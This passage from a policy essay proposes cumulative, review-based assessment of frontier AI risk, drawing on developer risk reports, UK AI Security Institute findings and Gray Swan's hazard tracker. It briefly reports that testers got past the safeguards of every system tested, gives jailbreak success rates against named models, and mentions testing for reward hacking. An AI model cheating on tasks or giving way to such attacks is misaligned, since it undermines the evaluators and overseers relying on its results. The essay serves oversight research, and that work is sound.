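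Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 against this standard, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers examined and 1.15 for how they did it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Scores also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44 overall.

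The score measures how informative a report is, so a poor test can still score high. A report that says nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, gets full marks for that item. Reviewers would still have to judge the risk of bias themselves, but audit cards would give them the facts to do so. Without the cards, a reviewer who wants to give less weight to tests by people whose income depends on the developer usually can't tell which tests those are.

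### From combined results to a verdict

The reviewers should state in their plan which results they will combine, by what method, and what they will do if the studies are too different to combine. For much of the AI record, they will have to report that they could not combine the results and explain why. That is still more informative than an average of unlike scores, because other researchers can learn which outcomes and comparison groups to use if they want their next study's results to be combined with others.

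A published verdict should report the level of risk and the reviewers' confidence in it separately. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Someone who compared only the labels would see no change. Medical reviewers often grade their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, alongside the size of the effect. If AI reviewers did this, readers could distinguish a "low" risk rating held with high certainty from one held with very low certainty, and see that only the second urgently needs more testing.

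The verdict should also specify what evidence would have changed it. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they examined did this for its biology tests. A decision rule set in advance does this automatically.

### Reopening old verdicts

In August 2026, Anthropic decided that its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons had been too favourable, though it still put the risk no higher than "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on those contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic had not noticed this when it published its first risk report in February. The models and their test scores had not changed, so a rule that prompted a review only when a new model came out would have missed the problem.

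Testers can say in advance when a verdict should expire. Staufer and colleagues suggest naming conditions such as substantial fine-tuning, a change to the system around the model, or a new kind of use. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) set conditions for applying its conclusion to later models, and it covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the assessment. The EU Code requires developers to update their reports to the AI Office if they have reason to think their justification for accepting a risk no longer holds.

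A cumulative review would revisit a verdict when the evidence behind it changes, as well as when the model or its use changes. If someone finds that a test has a faulty answer key, every verdict that relied on that test needs another look. If better elicitation reveals an ability in a new model that older models might also have had, the verdicts on those older models need another look too. To make this practical, each verdict would need a list of the results behind it, so that reviewers could find every verdict that relied on a faulty test.

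Reviewers can also calculate how much new evidence should reopen a verdict. In the earlier example, a model passed an outside test, which left a 0.2% chance that it was unsafe. If releasing an unsafe model does 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the assessor should reopen the verdict once the odds that the model is unsafe exceed 1 to 100. That requires evidence about 4.4 times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. A single report that is 2.5 times as likely would leave the verdict in place. Two independent reports of that strength would together be 6.25 times as likely, which is enough to reopen it, but an assessor who considers each one separately and then forgets it would leave the verdict in place both times.

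### Who already judges across models

Several organisations already publish assessments that cover more than one release. They differ in which models they include and whose evidence they use.

Anthropic's risk reports cover all the models it offers to the public on a given date, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic decides which internal models meet that standard, runs most of the tests and writes the conclusions. The reports also use evidence beyond any one model's tests. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case that the models would not sabotage the company's work with prior expectations, which are based partly on experience with earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty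 after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The August report also revealed a model that readers of system cards would not have known about. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best public models. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. This disclosure partly closes one of the gaps in the public record, but a risk report is about Anthropic's models and usually doesn't have to compare them with competitors'.

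The UK AI Security Institute covers more developers. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023 and reports on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Because its researchers gave the same kinds of tests to many models, they can draw conclusions that no single release would support. For example, they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort as the other.

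The institute chooses the models and mostly uses its own results, and it says the report is not a comprehensive literature review. It also avoids comparing named models or developers. Its charts often show only the best score so far, so a reader can see how much the best models have improved but not whether a particular release is acceptable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest of these publications to a literature review. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary page, the British government commissioned the report, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, with more than 100 independent experts from over 30 countries. The experts assess evidence about AI's abilities, its risks and ways of managing them, so the report can cover any developer's models and draw on anyone's studies. It does not make policy recommendations. It is organised by type of risk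 and is not a procedure for approving releases, so an assessor could use it as background but would still have to judge each model.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, had separate reports on 78 models in early December 2026. All of them were based on tests that the company's researchers wrote or gathered through public competitions. Gray Swan promises to run its tests on each new release and publish every result. This promise partly serves the purpose of a registry, because readers know about the tests before the results exist.

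The tracker allows direct comparisons between rivals. In its biological misuse test, attackers broke the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra in 2.9% of first attempts and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2%. But coverage is uneven. Gray Swan has tested 54 models for biological misuse but only 20 for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task). The tracker had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Most importantly, it records only Gray Swan's tests and does not weigh them against other people's, so a fault in one of its benchmarks would affect every model compared.

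### Practical objections

Speed is the most obvious difficulty. The median time a model stays at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index is about seven weeks, and participants in the laboratory trial of novices needed eight weeks to do the tasks. Even regular reports fall behind, since an Anthropic risk report can be up to 30 days out of date when it appears and the next one may be six months away. By then, readers would be relying on evidence about seven months old, and the leading model would probably have changed about four times.

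Most of the record is the same from one release to the next, so reviewers can search for, grade and combine the old evidence before a model arrives, then add the new model's results within days. If they are still waiting for a slow study, they can issue a provisional verdict and keep the safeguards that a bad result would require. A provisional verdict is riskier for a model that anyone can download, so reviewers have good reason to insist on more evidence before release.

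Cost is a weaker objection for benchmarks than for studies with people, because sharing benchmark results saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agents, repeated runs or human graders. An uplift trial of about 700 people, the size needed for the decision rule above, would cost nearly $9 million at the laboratory trial's cost per person. No developer could sensibly pay for that at every release, but several could share the cost of one trial a year, especially as they all need the answer.

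Developers may also object that they would have to reveal trade secrets. Anthropic redacts its public risk reports partly for this reason, but it discloses where each redaction is and aims to explain it briefly. It shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. Outside reviewers could work under similar terms, reading the full results and publishing only their conclusions.

Competition law may complicate the sharing of test results, because it can restrict what rivals tell one another about their plans. A developer that sent its competitors the results for an unreleased model might reveal how good the model was and when it would launch. Sending the results to an independent reviewer instead should reduce this risk, if the reviewer does not pass them on. Lawyers would have to work out the details in each country, and regulators could help by stating in advance which arrangements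 they would accept.

Some test details would help an attacker. The AI Security Institute does not disclose its high-risk tasks, and Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private. A cumulative review could still use such tests if an outside expert had checked them. The proposal for a registry raises a subtler worry that leaving out dangerous research would create gaps that show a novice where to look. It also notes that this argument would count against any clear map of the field. Registry entries can avoid the problem by describing tests broadly enough that a missing detail does not stand out.

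Reviewers who are both expert and independent are harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recognises that outside assessors can add "methodological independence", but it describes arrangements that the developers themselves make. Gray Swan has useful expertise partly because it works for developers. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them evaluations and safety training, so Gray Swan may have customers among the companies it ranks. Some testers also face limits on what they may say, as in an arrangement described in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), where they could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work.

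Anthropic sets fairly demanding standards for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company, and their revenue and reputation must not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar firms. They may criticise the company publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic selects them, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

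Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, or if the trust asks for one. Anthropic has judged that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed that threshold. If that judgment is wrong, it could exempt Anthropic from the review most likely to find the mistake. It would be better to require outside review on a fixed schedule and let somebody other than the developer choose the reviewers. METR's criticism of the February report suggests that a group with private access can still disagree in public.

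### Three ways to organise the work

A cumulative review can take different forms for different releases. Reviewers could maintain a public review and update it whenever important evidence appears. For minor releases, they could write a short review covering any changes since the last full one. Regulators could also hold a confidential file of all developers' results, as they do for medicines.

| Arrangement | Evidence available | Likely speed | Main weakness |
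|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously updated public review | Published results and whatever developers volunteer | Weeks after new evidence | Unpublished results remain missing |
| Short review for minor releases | The last full review and a few new tests | Days | Repeats any mistake in the last full review |
| Confidential file held by a regulator | Published and unpublished results from all developers under the duty | Depends on the regulator's staff | Outsiders cannot check the conclusions |

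A continuously updated review suits questions that matter for many models, such as whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. Researchers could add each new trial without starting again. But they would have to keep updating the review after it was first published, which is hard when they depend on short grants and get more credit for new papers than for maintaining old ones.

Developers already do something like the short review. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists comparison with previously evaluated models as a common type of assessment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable earlier model. In a cumulative review, the assessor would also check whether anyone had since cast doubt on the verdict for the earlier model. That might take an hour if the verdict came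 with a list of the results behind it. The short review should have an expiry date, so that a series of small releases eventually leads to a full review.

The confidential file is the only one of the three that deals directly with selective disclosure. In Europe, drug companies also have to send regulators safety reports after a medicine goes on sale, usually every six months for the first two years. To make good use of the reports it receives under the EU Code, the AI Office would need enough technical staff to reanalyse the results. A regulator that holds a large file but has too few analysts to check it might give false reassurance.

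I think the best arrangement would use all three, with the file as the foundation. The regulator could tell the public reviewers how many relevant results they had not seen and whether those results would change the conclusion, without revealing the details. Developers could use short reviews for minor updates as long as both the file and the public review remained consistent with the earlier verdict.

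Researchers should also get access to the file after a delay. Turner and colleagues could measure how far journals had exaggerated the benefits of antidepressants only because they could compare the articles with the FDA's reviews. Two years after a model's release, newer models will usually have overtaken it, and most of its test results will have lost their commercial value. Researchers could then check which tests had predicted problems in real use and which developers had left out unwelcome results. Regulators would have to withhold anything that could still help someone build a weapon.
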